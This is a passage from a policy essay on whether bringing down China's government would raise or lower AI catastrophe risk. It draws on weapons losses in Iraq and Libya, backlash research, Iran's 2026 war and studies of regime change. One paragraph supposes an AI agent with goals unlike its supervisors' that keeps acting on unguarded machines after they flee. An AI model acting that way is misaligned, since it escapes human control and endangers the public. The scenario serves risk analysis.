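Ordinary explosives were a bigger loss. Before the war, inspectors had monitored more than 300 tonnes of powerful explosives at Al Qaqaa, south of Baghdad. The new Iraqi government reported in 2004 that all of it was missing and blamed looting after the fall of Baghdad, although some American officials suggested that Saddam's forces had moved it earlier. Satellite pictures also showed that people had taken apart whole buildings full of precision equipment. The thieves mostly seem to have wanted the metal, and some missile engines that the United Nations had been tracking turned up in scrapyards in Jordan and the Netherlands.

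The most worrying loss was of people with weapons expertise. Field (2026), in *Trump wants regime change in Iran*, recounts how the insurgency grew and the Islamic State captured a large part of Iraq in 2014. One of the Islamic State's chemical weapons specialists, Abu Malik, had worked at Saddam's main chemical weapons plant before joining al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. The Islamic State later made and used crude mustard gas. Although it had far better engineers and more money than most terrorist groups, its chemical weapons killed very few people compared with its guns and bombs.

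Libya had a smaller stock of dangerous technology to lose control of, because Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme in 2003. According to Fortune (2026), no real government followed after rebels killed him in October 2011, and militias took over much of the country. The militias also looted his arsenals. He had bought about 20,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. An American-funded team had found and disabled about 5,000 by early 2012, but nobody knew how many of the rest still worked or who had them. UN investigators later traced Libyan weapons to more than a dozen countries. Heavily armed Tuareg fighters who returned from Libya to Mali started a rebellion there in January 2012.

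Guards, however, kept control of the desert depot that held Libya's remaining mustard gas, and foreign experts helped to destroy the gas by early 2014. In 2016 ships took the leftover chemicals abroad. Even in a country with two rival governments, a few people could protect a small stock at one remote site, and every important faction was willing to give it up. In March 2023 inspectors found that about 2.5 tonnes of unenriched uranium had disappeared from another site, and a local militia said soon afterwards that it had found the drums nearby.

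In all three countries, portable and immediately useful items spread most easily. Looters dumped uranium on the ground because they had no use for it, but any militia could use a rifle or an artillery shell. It also mattered a great deal whether the guards stayed. The military disintegration that Downes describes therefore creates potential insurgents and may also leave weapons unguarded.

### Who would guard an AI programme

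No state with an advanced AI programme has ever broken down, so conclusions about AI are inferred from these cases and from how AI systems work.

China probably has no agency that guards AI models the way the Soviet directorate guarded nuclear warheads. Its best-known models belong to companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which rely on their own security staff and cloud engineers. In a crisis, the army or the security ministry might send troops to the laboratories. But the same commanders would also have to protect hundreds of nuclear warheads, and they would be right to send their most reliable soldiers to the warheads first.

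Model weights would be much harder to keep in one place than warheads. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes in a common format, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy it and leave the original, so nobody would find anything missing. Smirnov had to take his uranium out in small amounts over several months, whereas an employee with the right access might need only an afternoon. Guards also can't prove they have every copy. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and some copies might be on those machines when the government fell.

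In other ways, weights are easier to secure than warheads. Dismantling a warhead takes a specialized factory, but a custodian can wipe a file, or destroy the key to an encrypted one, almost at once. If a few trusted people held the keys, a stolen drive might be useless. That would work only if the company had set up this system beforehand and the keyholders were willing to destroy something worth billions. It also would not contain models that Chinese companies have already published. The additional danger would come from stronger unreleased models and from versions without the safeguards that companies add before release.

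Data centres are more like missile silos, since nobody can carry one away and they stop working without electricity or cooling. A militia that captured one would need engineers, spare parts and a steady power supply, and an enemy could shut it down by cutting a power line. The chips inside are easier to move. Looters in Iraq took precision machines for scrap, but advanced AI chips are valuable enough that smugglers would know what they were taking. One or two stolen servers could run a single copy of a very large model. Training a new one takes thousands of chips working together, and a smuggler could hardly assemble that many without attracting attention.

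Engineers would be the hardest to hold on to, as weapons scientists were in the 1990s, because nobody can confiscate their knowledge of how to make training efficient. But they would have better job prospects than Soviet germ-weapons experts, whose skills had a small civilian market. AI companies in other countries would be eager to hire them, which would keep most of them away from terrorists and criminals but would also move China's expertise to its rivals' laboratories. A fund like the one for Soviet scientists could help those whom companies didn't want or whose families couldn't leave.

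A working AI system also needs supervision in a way that a stored warhead doesn't. An unattended warhead generally becomes less reliable, while an AI agent with network access keeps acting for as long as its computers are running, even if its supervisors have fled. If its goals differed from theirs, there would be fewer people to stop it and more unguarded machines for it to use. This is the most direct way a civil war could cause a loss of control, and it depends on AI being able to keep operating without the companies that built it.

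### AI in the hands of rival factions

A losing faction would have strong reasons to use AI recklessly. Safety tests take time, and commanders who expect to be in prison or dead within weeks have little reason to worry about what a system might do next year. They might let AI choose targets or attack an opponent's power grid, and remove any safeguards that got in the way. Foreign powers could make this worse by supplying chips and models to their preferred side, as outsiders supplied arms in Syria.

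Surveillance records would be valuable from the first day of a civil war. China's government holds identity records, location data and photographs of faces for more than a billion people. Whoever controlled these records could search them for officers likely to change sides or for the families of enemy soldiers. If the country split up, each region might keep its own part of the surveillance system, and people could end up living under several smaller police states that use the same equipment.

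A faction could also use dangerous models to bargain, by offering the weights to a foreign government in return for weapons or threatening to publish them unless it got a share of power. Ukraine gave up its warheads in exchange for money and promises, and Washington and Moscow could confirm that the warheads had left. A buyer of model weights could never know whether the seller had kept a copy or sold another one, so a similar deal for weights would be much less useful.

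One side might also win quickly because it had the best AI. A quick victory could save many lives in the short run, but the winner would be a small armed group that had just learned it could rule with machines and few followers. That is very close to the seizure of power that Forethought describes, so an intervention meant to prevent an AI-entrenched autocracy might have helped create one.

### Whether disorder could stop dangerous training

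Someone who mainly fears new and more powerful AI could argue that a civil war in China would make the world safer. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips running for weeks or months, reliable electricity, and a large expert staff. A country at war with itself would struggle to provide any of these. The Soviet collapse did similar damage to much weapons research. Russian spending on science fell by well over half in the 1990s, and much of Biopreparat ran out of money.

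In the earlier example, the risk was 30 percent after a civil war and 12 percent if the government was left alone. If disorder stopped enough training to lower the risk after a civil war to 8 percent, a successful attempt would reduce the risk however likely civil war was. Pointing out that civil wars are terrible is therefore not enough to dismiss the argument, because someone could accept that one would kill millions of people and still believe that it made an AI catastrophe less likely.

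But several things would have to go right. The halt would have to last, and factions would have to neglect AI even though it might help them win. The engineers who left could not speed up research elsewhere. American companies would also have to slow down in response, because a halt in China alone would remove only China's part of the danger from new models. They would have less reason to fear China, but they would still be competing with one another, and politicians might see the collapse as a chance to get permanently ahead.

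The argument also leaves out other dangers, because its formula counts only AI catastrophes. A fight over hundreds of nuclear warheads could kill an enormous number of people even if AI played no part. A war in China could also spread to Taiwan and cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips. That might slow AI everywhere, but it would give governments a strong reason to fight over the factories.

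Timing probably matters most. If a state broke down before training an extremely dangerous model, thieves could take only systems not much stronger than those anyone can already download, and the halt in training might have some benefit. If it broke down afterward, the halt would come too late to prevent the model, and the chaos would make it easier to steal. Advocates who want to wait until democracies have a commanding lead in AI would be trying to destabilize a rival whose own models had also become much more powerful.

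## Nationalist backlash and the governments that survive

A strong government usually survives an attempt to bring it down, as most Soviet allies did in O'Rourke's data. *F*, the risk if the attempt fails, depends largely on what that government's rulers do next.

Critics of destabilization often predict a nationalist backlash, but they use the phrase for two things that can happen independently. The public may rally to its government, or the government may use the attack to justify purging rivals, jailing its critics and promoting hardliners.

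The first is the rally effect. In a 1970 study of American presidents' approval ratings, the political scientist John Mueller expected a rally after events that were international, involved the country and its leader directly, and were sudden and dramatic. A foreign plot to overthrow the government fits this description well if the public hears about it. People may feel closer to their leaders because they are angry at the foreigners. Opposition politicians also tend to go quiet in a crisis, so voters hear less criticism. In a dictatorship, censors can suppress criticism at any time.

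### Telling the two effects apart

The best evidence of a rally would be surveys from before and after the attack in which people could answer without fear. Where there are no such surveys, behaviour can help. For example, former protesters who volunteer for the army without being pressured have probably rallied. A crackdown is easier to observe, even in a closed country, because outsiders can often count arrests and executions and see who gets the top jobs. After the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran's police said they had arrested 21,000 suspects.

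A lack of protests is poor evidence of how people view their government. They may be staying home because they support it, because the police are shooting protesters, or because bombs are falling.

The effects of a crackdown can also last longer than the rise in public support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack raises support for a government by 20 percentage points and that the gain halves every six months. After two years, only 1.25 points are left. But if the government has shot its moderate officials in the meantime, their replacements may hold their jobs for decades. The crackdown is probably the bigger worry for AI policy.

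### Experiments on foreign interference

In the most detailed experiment on how people react to foreign interference, Tomz and Weeks tested what Americans think when a foreign power takes sides in a U.S. election (*Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, 2020). They gave the main figures in a 2019 newspaper article, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*.

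In March and April 2018 they asked 2,948 adults to read a made-up story about a foreign country and the 2024 presidential election. The country was China, Turkey or Pakistan. When it stayed out of the election, 5 percent of readers disapproved of its behaviour. In the other versions it helped the winning candidate. The table shows how much disapproval rose.

| What the foreign country did | Rise in disapproval (percentage points) |
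|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
| Endorsed a candidate and threatened consequences if that candidate lost | 52 |
| Spread damaging but true information | 75 |
| Spread lies | 81 |
| Hacked into voting machines | 85 |
| Gave money | 86 |

The foreigners got little credit for telling the truth. That might be a warning to anyone who hopes to weaken the Chinese Communist Party with accurate broadcasts, although Americans can already get accurate news and may see less need than Chinese audiences for foreigners to supply it.

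The anger was also partisan. Disapproval among Democrats rose by 53 points when the foreign country endorsed a Republican, but by only 26 when it endorsed a Democrat. Democrats' trust in the election and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when endorsements or threats favoured the Republican, and barely moved when they favoured the Democrat. Republicans reacted in much the same way to interference that favoured the other party. The interference therefore divided the country rather than rallying it. Most people also rejected a military response, even if the foreign country had targeted their own party. Tomz and Weeks conclude that this kind of interference can weaken an adversary without creating the public demand for retaliation that a military attack would.

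This result is encouraging for advocates of destabilization, but it comes from readers of a hypothetical story in a country with two large parties. Most Chinese citizens have no legal opposition party to side with. Also, a few leaders whose own jobs were at stake would decide whether to retaliate, and they might be much less forgiving than the public.

A survey experiment in Lebanon, where foreign interference was real, found a similar split. The United States favoured one of the two main coalitions in the June 2009 parliamentary election, and Iran favoured the other. After the vote, *Taking Sides in Other People’s Elections* (Corstange and Marinov, 2012) compared reactions to a foreign message backing a particular side with reactions to one backing only the democratic process. The partisan message polarized voters over foreign relations. Supporters of the favoured side wanted closer ties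 with the outside power, and supporters of the other side wanted more distant ones. Corstange and Marinov expected the message about process to have a moderating effect.

In a related survey of 2,500 Lebanese voters after the same election, Marinov (2011) found that it was educated and politically sophisticated people who rejected partisan interference, because they thought it was bad for democracy. A foreign campaign in China would need people like these to run ministries and laboratories after the Communist Party lost power.

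### Chinese opinion under American pressure

A rally is harder to measure in China, because people may be afraid to criticize the party. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested for this fear in a 2024 study with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. More than 90 percent of people said they supported the party when the researchers asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent.

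This gap makes any survey about American restrictions on chips and other technology harder to interpret. If reported support for the party rose five points after a new round of export controls, people might have become more patriotic, or they might just be more careful about what they tell strangers. A good test would remind a randomly chosen group of the restrictions, leave the others unreminded, and use list experiments to measure what both groups thought of the government.

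Shopping habits offer a rough alternative. In May 2019 the United States restricted the sale of American technology to Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. By that autumn, the research firm Canalys put Huawei's share of the Chinese smartphone market at 42 percent, up from about 25 percent a year earlier. Many buyers seem to have wanted to support the company, but Huawei was also selling harder at home because its new phones were less attractive abroad without Google's apps. Even a purely patriotic purchase shows support for a Chinese company, and perhaps for China, more than for the party.

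An attack that kills people produces a stronger reaction. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said the bombing was a mistake, but very few people in China believed it. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing for several days. The Chinese government, which had faced student demonstrations against the party in Beijing ten years earlier, provided buses for some of the student protesters, then calmed the protests once they had served their purpose.

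### Rallies that fade or never happen

The 1999 protests did not disrupt relations between China and the United States for long. By November the two countries had agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization. Rally-round-the-flag effects in other countries have also tended to be brief. George W. Bush's approval rating jumped from 51 to 90 percent after the attacks of September 2001 but was back to about 50 percent by early 2004.

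Many crises produce no rally. Bradley Lian and John Oneal found that the president's approval changed by an average of zero across 102 occasions between 1950 and 1984 when the United States used military force. This suggests that famous rallies are well known partly because they are unusual, but it is limited evidence about countries under attack, since most of these operations were far from American soil.

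Serbia is a closer comparison. NATO bombed it for 78 days in the same 1999 war, and people in Belgrade held concerts and wore paper targets on their clothes in defiance. Some of them disliked Slobodan Milosevic but were defending their city. He lost power in October 2000, only sixteen months after the bombing ended. Argentina's military government faced large protests in March 1982. A few days later it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, and cheering crowds filled the square where people had protested. The junta's leader lost power within days of Argentina's surrender in June.

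The Greek colonels didn't get even a short rally in public support. In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after the Greek dictatorship backed a coup there. Greeks had good reason to be angry at Turkey, but the regime was unpopular and had plainly caused the crisis, and it handed power to civilians within days.

Public anger at foreigners therefore helps a government most if people already found their government tolerable and don't blame it for the attack. The Communist Party would probably do better on both counts than the Greek colonels did. It has raised living standards enormously, and its censors would strongly influence whom people blamed. That could change if the party failed in a long war or a deep depression.

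### The 2026 war with Iran

The war that Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026 is the most recent test of what happens to a government under attack, and Iran is much larger than most of the countries on O'Rourke's and Downes's lists. An air strike on the first day killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989. According to *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026), the strike also injured Khamenei's son Mojtaba and killed Mojtaba's wife and a son.

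Donald Trump told Iranians that day to take over their government once the bombing was finished. The hope had some basis. In a large online survey in December 2022, 81 percent of respondents inside Iran rejected the Islamic Republic, though people willing to answer such a survey were probably more hostile than most. Protests over the collapsing currency had spread across the country in the weeks before the war. Security forces ended them in January by killing thousands of people, more than 3,000 even by the government's own count.

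No uprising on that scale followed the strikes. The killing of Khamenei didn't leave a power vacuum either, because under Iran's constitution a council of three holds the leader's powers until the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, chooses a successor. The assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba about a week after the strike. Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, a June profile by AFP, describes him as barely known to the public. He had never held a government post, but observers believed he was second-in-command in his father's office.

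Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. By June there was a plan for 60 days of negotiations. *60-day negotiation framework, seven conditions* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, listed Iran's demands, which included compensation for war damage, the lifting of sanctions, sovereignty over the strait and an end to the dispute over its nuclear programme.

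In August Mojtaba put Mohsen Rezaei in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei commanded the Revolutionary Guards during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. The Guards are a military force separate from the regular army, created after the 1979 revolution to protect the new regime, and they also control much of the economy. In September Rezaei ruled out a return to pre-war diplomacy with the United States, according to Press TV's *Iran’s top security official says no return to pre-war diplomacy with US* (2026).

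By early December the strait was still closed and the blockade still in place. Rezaei appeared on CNN on 30 November in his Guards uniform and said the strait would not reopen until Washington accepted seven conditions. Azizi reports that Rezaei also named possible targets if the war resumed, including the dozens of data centres under construction in the Gulf, many with American investment. A government that survives an attempt to overthrow it can therefore threaten other countries' AI infrastructure, even if it has no advanced AI programme of its own.

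### Did the war harden the regime or weaken it?

Azizi, an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, thinks Mojtaba is consolidating power and that Rezaei's appointment shows the rise of hardliners closer to the new leader. Others think the Guards have gained at his expense. In *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, Perry (2026) reported that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures believed the Guards might now dominate the most important decisions. The two accounts differ about who is in charge, but in both the new government is more military than the old one.

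The war could plausibly have caused this. Soldiers become more important in wartime, and an official who suggests a compromise with people who have just killed the country's leader can look like a traitor. *Iran's fractious power struggle* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that in July hardliners were accusing "compromisers" of betrayal over the ceasefire, an accusation that is easy to make and hard to disprove.

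The other reading is that the regime has survived but is weaker than it looks. Mojtaba has not appeared in public since the strike, and he avoids even audio and video recordings. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, noted that he missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and did not send even a written message. In the same month, Ynet's *Conservatives vs. conservatives* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Iran's conservatives had split. Pragmatists wanted a deal with the United States, hardliners opposed concessions, and generals and rival factions were fighting over the future of the regime. The Jerusalem Post's *How will Mojtaba Khamenei hold onto power in a post-war Iran?* suggested that his uncertain grip on power could lead to both new policies and internal conflict.

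The order of events somewhat favours the first reading. Most of these reports of division date from June and July, and the appointments since then suggest that the hardliners are winning. But defeating other conservatives does not make them secure against the public, and a government with little oil revenue and an unseen leader could still fall quickly. Both readings may well be right, in which case the war has produced a government that is harder to deal with and more likely to break down.

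Iran is good evidence for the second kind of backlash and weak evidence for the first. People who had watched the security forces kill thousands of protesters in January had an obvious reason to stay home in March, whatever they thought of the bombing. The war of June 2025 had also led to much talk of national unity, but six months later crowds were calling for the end of the regime.

Some of the hardening might have happened anyway. Ali Khamenei was 86, and Iranians had talked about Mojtaba as a possible successor for years. In peacetime, though, Mojtaba would have had to defend a hereditary succession in a republic whose founders had overthrown a king, and older, more cautious figures might have had more say.

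The new arrangement makes any agreement harder. A foreign government that wants limits on a dangerous technology needs to know who can promise those limits and enforce them. Iran's leader communicates in writing or through deputies, and his subordinates have accused one another of treason for negotiating. If something similar happened in China, the United States might have no one to make an AI deal with.

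### Nasser after Suez

Britain and France made a similar bet in 1956, after Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, took over the mostly British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, whose aircraft began bombing two days later. British planners expected the bombing, together with leaflets and radio broadcasts, to turn Egyptians against Nasser. Egyptians did not rise up, and American financial pressure forced Britain to accept a ceasefire on 6 November.

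Nasser came out of the crisis a hero across the Arab world, and the rally behind him lasted much longer than most. He also used the crisis to seize British and French businesses and expel thousands of foreigners and Egyptian Jews, so Egypt shows both kinds of backlash. He had been popular beforehand and could present the result as a victory, although his army had lost most of the battles. Mojtaba Khamenei, by contrast, inherited a regime that many Iranians already hated. Chinese leaders would presumably hope for Nasser's outcome, but they couldn't rely on another superpower to stop the attack.

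### How Chinese leaders see foreign subversion

Since the 1950s, Chinese leaders have expected foreigners to try to destabilize their government. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, gave speeches about encouraging "peaceful change" in communist countries, and in November 1959 Mao Zedong circulated some of the speeches to colleagues with his own comments. The party came to call the danger "peaceful evolution", meaning that the West would use ideas, trade and cultural contact to turn a communist country capitalist without a war. Mao thought the revolutionaries' grandchildren would be the most susceptible.

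The idea became much more important after the protests of 1989. That autumn, Deng Xiaoping said the West was waging a third world war without gun smoke. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and between 2003 and 2005 protesters brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Chinese officials blamed these "colour revolutions" largely on American money and foreign charities. In 2017 China put foreign non-governmental organizations under police supervision, and in 2022 Xi Jinping urged Russia and the Central Asian states to stop outsiders from starting colour revolutions.

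Some of this is an excuse that lets officials blame complaints about wages or corruption on foreign plotters. But the fear has a real basis, since the CIA parachuted agents into China in 1952 and American writers still publish plans like Hudson's "Phase 0".

In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, applied the same fear to AI. His article appeared in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) calls it the ministry's most detailed account of AI risk. Chen listed six dangers and put political security first. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June. He warned that "hostile forces" could use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk.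 China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him calling this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

The next two dangers on Chen's list were cyberattacks and spying. The Chinese text cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI has transformed hacking. It then lists foreign technology restrictions, problems of social order such as biased algorithms, and finally war. Chen's example is the war between America, Israel and Iran, where he says AI has moved from a supporting role to a key one. That war began with the killing of the head of a hostile government, which a Chinese security official would almost certainly have noticed.

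None of the six is the danger that AI will escape human control. This contrasts with the *Qiushi* article that appeared two months later and with Xi's speech in July, in which, according to a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, he called for keeping AI under human control at all times. Different parts of the government may worry about different things, and a spy chief's job is to focus on foreign threats.

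### Tighter control or more secrecy

Fear of subversion could push Chinese AI policy in two directions. One is tighter control at home. Chen wants stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks, and laws that cover research and development as well as finished products. Xi called for similar measures in his speech, including early warnings and emergency responses. Officials who built such a system to catch fake videos of Xi could also use it to find out which companies were training the largest models and order them to stop, an ability that an international agreement on AI would require.

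Controls designed to protect the party might do little for safety, though. Checking that a chatbot won't insult the leadership doesn't reveal whether it would deceive its developers. The fear also doesn't seem to make China want less AI, since a party that fears American AI has a reason to build its own. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a translation of part of Chen's article, Cowhig (2026) notes that China plans to advance on all AI fronts despite these concerns. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, Puel (2026) likewise describes the AI race in China as inseparable from the need to preserve party control.

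The other direction is secrecy. Chen warns that foreign spies use AI to gather Chinese data, and that careless users leak more of it through foreign products. An official who took this seriously would want fewer foreign visitors in laboratories, less published research and less travel by leading scientists, and would suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Chinese and Western safety researchers, who now read each other's papers and meet at conferences, would find it harder to warn each other about a dangerous result.

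If an American operation were exposed, Chinese AI development would probably become more secretive. If Chinese investigators found that a foreign agency had recruited people at an AI company, the state security ministry would have a strong case for taking over the company's security. Scientists with friends abroad, who often know the most about foreign safety research, would come under suspicion. As in Iran, anyone who argued for a deal with the attackers would be taking a personal risk.

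Advocates of destabilization can answer that this fear is nearly seventy years old and that American restraint has never ended it. If Chinese leaders already assume that Washington wants to overthrow them, they would learn nothing new from a real attempt, and *F* would be barely higher than *L*. This argument has some merit, since the party polices foreign charities and censors foreign news even when relations are good. But the fear has not been constant. China let thousands of foreign organizations work there in the 1990s and 2000s, and at the Shenzhen summit in November it was still willing to discuss AI with the United States. Proof of a plot would leave much less room for that kind of contact than a general suspicion of foreigners does.

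## How successor governments behave

If a government falls and the country avoids civil war, *W* (the risk after a successful attempt) depends on what the new rulers do with the laboratories they inherit. Friendliness, democracy and care with dangerous technology don't always go together, though advocates of regime change tend to picture a successor with all three. Brazil returned to civilian rule in 1985 while its navy kept enriching uranium in secret. The shah of Iran was a close American ally for 25 years and ruled as a dictator.

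### Cooperation with the intervener

In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke (2016) tested whether overt and covert regime change improves relations between the two states involved. They looked at militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to open war. Most regime changes left such disputes as likely as before or made them more likely.

One explanation is the problem of competing principals, in which a new leader answers to both the intervener and people at home. A leader who carries out the intervener's agenda makes domestic enemies, who may force a change of course or take power and turn the country against the intervener.

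In Zaire, the new government turned against its sponsor in little more than a year. Rwanda wanted to stop cross-border raids by Hutu militias, some of whose members had carried out the 1994 genocide. In May 1997 its army helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko, and a Rwandan officer became Kabila's army chief. Many Congolese regarded Kabila as Rwanda's puppet. In July 1998 he ordered the Rwandan troops home, and within days Rwanda invaded again. Kabila then armed the same militias that Rwanda had expected him to suppress. The new war drew in several other African countries and probably killed millions of people, mostly through hunger and disease.

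An example with invented numbers shows why a leader might turn on a patron. Suppose a leader who obeys the patron has a 30 percent chance of losing power to opponents at home, and one who disobeys has a 10 percent chance. If the patron can remove a disobedient leader 40 percent of the time, disobeying carries a total risk of 46 percent, so obeying is safer. If the patron can do it only 5 percent of the time, the total falls to 14.5 percent, and disobeying is safer. Rwanda could send its army back, but the United States could hardly do that to a Chinese leader who had just taken command of hundreds of nuclear warheads. Its influence over a successor would therefore probably fade soon after the handover.

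Other evidence is more favourable to regime change. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter 2008) examined how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states from 1914 to 2001, and found that it lasted longer when the war had ended in foreign-imposed regime change. This effect faded over time if the victor had installed a puppet, but not if it had installed a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. Reiter adds that regime change has kept the peace more reliably than peacekeeping troops.

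The two studies make different comparisons. Lo and colleagues start with countries that have just fought each other, where the alternative to regime change is often a ceasefire that leaves both governments in place and their quarrel unsettled. Regime change might look good compared with such a poor alternative. Downes and O'Rourke also include secret operations against governments that the intervener was not fighting and might never have fought. They count threats and minor clashes as conflict, whereas Lo and colleagues measure how long the peace lasted.

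The Second World War also provides many of the best examples of lasting peace after regime change. But the victors had destroyed the losers' armies and occupied their territory, so it is hard to say how much of the peace was due to the new governments. The effect of puppets fades, roughly as Downes and O'Rourke's explanation predicts. An attempt against China would involve no conquest or occupation, so their result is probably the better guide.

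In *Taking the Gamble*, James Fearon doubts that the usual tests measure what interveners wanted. He argues that the American presidents who installed friendly dictators during the Cold War cared little about democracy or how long a particular dictator lasted. They wanted to keep out left-wing governments that might side with the Soviet Union or cut American companies' profits, and he thinks the policy was arguably effective. By the same reasoning, someone who fears an AI catastrophe should care mainly about whether the successor government limits AI, even if it disagrees with Washington about everything else.

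### Iran from 1953 to 1979

Iran shows how much the verdict on a coup can depend on the period considered. In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddegh, the prime minister who had nationalized the British-run oil industry. Power passed to the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who had reigned since 1941 but had shared authority with elected politicians.

The shah gave the United States much of what it wanted. American companies got a 40 percent share in the consortium that ran Iran's oil industry from 1954, and Iran joined a pro-Western alliance the following year. American listening posts near the Soviet border monitored Soviet missile tests. But the shah became more independent over time. In December 1973 he led the Gulf oil producers in more than doubling the price of oil, which hurt the American economy badly. He also began an ambitious nuclear power programme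 and resisted American attempts to control what Iran did with its used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium.

The shah's closeness to Washington also lost him support at home. In 1964 Iran's parliament gave American military personnel immunity from Iranian courts. The cleric Ruhollah Khomeini denounced this as a surrender of the country's independence, and the government exiled him. He returned in February 1979 to lead the revolution that ended the monarchy. That November, students seized the American embassy and held 52 Americans until January 1981. The Islamic Republic has been hostile to the United States for 47 years, nearly twice as long as the shah was an American ally, and the two countries went to war in 2026.

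The coup was only one cause of this. Inflation, corruption and the secret police also turned Iranians against the shah, and many things could have gone differently in 25 years. But the coup removed a popular politician who might have offered an alternative to both the shah and the clerics, and it gave Khomeini's followers good reason to fear that the Americans would try it again.

Someone who wants to change China's government because of AI could reply that 25 years of cooperation is plenty. If the most dangerous period is the next five or ten years, a successor needs to cooperate only until researchers have learned to make advanced AI safe. This argument is reasonable, and it makes the Iranian precedent look better than it usually does. But a new government is least secure in its early years, when looking like a foreign tool would endanger it most. The shah was also easier to keep loyal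 than a Chinese leader would be, because he relied on American weapons and feared the neighboring Soviet Union.

### Whether successors become democratic

Many advocates expect a democratic successor to be safer even if it is not especially obedient. Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied seventy twentieth-century regime changes and found that they rarely led to democracy. Their policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that the targets made little democratic progress compared with similar countries without a regime change. Democratic interveners did no better than dictatorships, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

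Interveners who removed a leader and left the institutions alone had the worst results. Leaders who owe their position to foreigners often have few supporters at home, so they are reluctant to risk a fair election. Sponsoring elections and building new institutions helped only in countries that were already economically developed and fairly homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. The governments of poor and divided countries are the easiest to overthrow, but these countries are the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

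Peceny thinks the choice of cases may make intervention look worse than it is. The data leave out El Salvador and the Philippines, where the United States pushed friendly authoritarian governments to liberalize without deposing the leader. They also leave out countries such as Bosnia, where foreign troops enforced a peace settlement and helped set up new institutions. Adding failed attempts would make intervention look worse, and he expects the two effects might cancel out.

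West Germany and Japan had all the favourable conditions. Both were industrialized countries with little ethnic or linguistic diversity, and both had held competitive elections before their dictatorships. The Allies also occupied both for years, dissolved their armed forces and supervised new constitutions, which they could not do in most countries. American troops cut up Japan's cyclotrons, machines for nuclear research, and threw them into Tokyo Bay.

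Even so, Japanese politicians resisted some American demands. *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 military occupations between 1815 and 2003, examines how they opposed those that would have hurt them, including demands to rearm. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru turned down repeated requests for a large army because he wanted to spend the money on recovery. The occupation survived such disagreements partly because both countries feared the Soviet Union and Japan wanted American protection. Japanese leaders could therefore please both Washington and much of their own public, which Kabila could not do.

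China would meet some of the conditions, since it is far more developed and less ethnically divided than Afghanistan or Iraq was. But its only competitive national elections were more than a century ago, under a very limited franchise, and a foreign occupation is out of the question. It might be a better candidate for democracy than most past targets, but it would lack some of the advantages West Germany had.

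### Assassinations and CIA operations

The most favourable evidence about removing a single dictator comes from assassinations. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) identifies 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. It concentrates on the 251 in which the attacker actually used the weapon. Whether the leader then died was often a matter of luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb would probably have killed him, because bad weather forced him to take a train instead of flying. Comparing deaths with near misses largely avoids the selection effect that complicates research on coups and invasions.

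After an autocrat's assassination, a transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the rules. The effect on democracy lasted at least ten years but had weakened considerably after twenty. Killing a democratic leader made no difference to the country's institutions.

Assassination is still an unreliable way to promote democracy. About 75 percent of the attempts failed, and Jones and Olken find some evidence that a failure makes democratic change slightly less likely, perhaps because the survivor cracks down. If success raised the chance of democracy by 10 percentage points and failure lowered it by 3, which would give the 13-point difference, an attempt with a 25 percent chance of success would raise that chance by only a quarter of a point on average. How the 13 points divide between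 success and failure is much less certain than the total, but Jones and Olken also conclude that attempts have little effect on average. They found signs that a leader's death made small wars worse.

This study is in some tension with the finding that removing only the leader rarely brings democracy. One likely reason is that most assassins were not working for a foreign power with a replacement in mind, so local politicians were left to fight or bargain over who came next. A foreign intervener often favours someone it can work with, who may have no interest in elections. The death of one man may also matter less where an organized group can quickly replace him, as Iran's clerics did after Khamenei's death.

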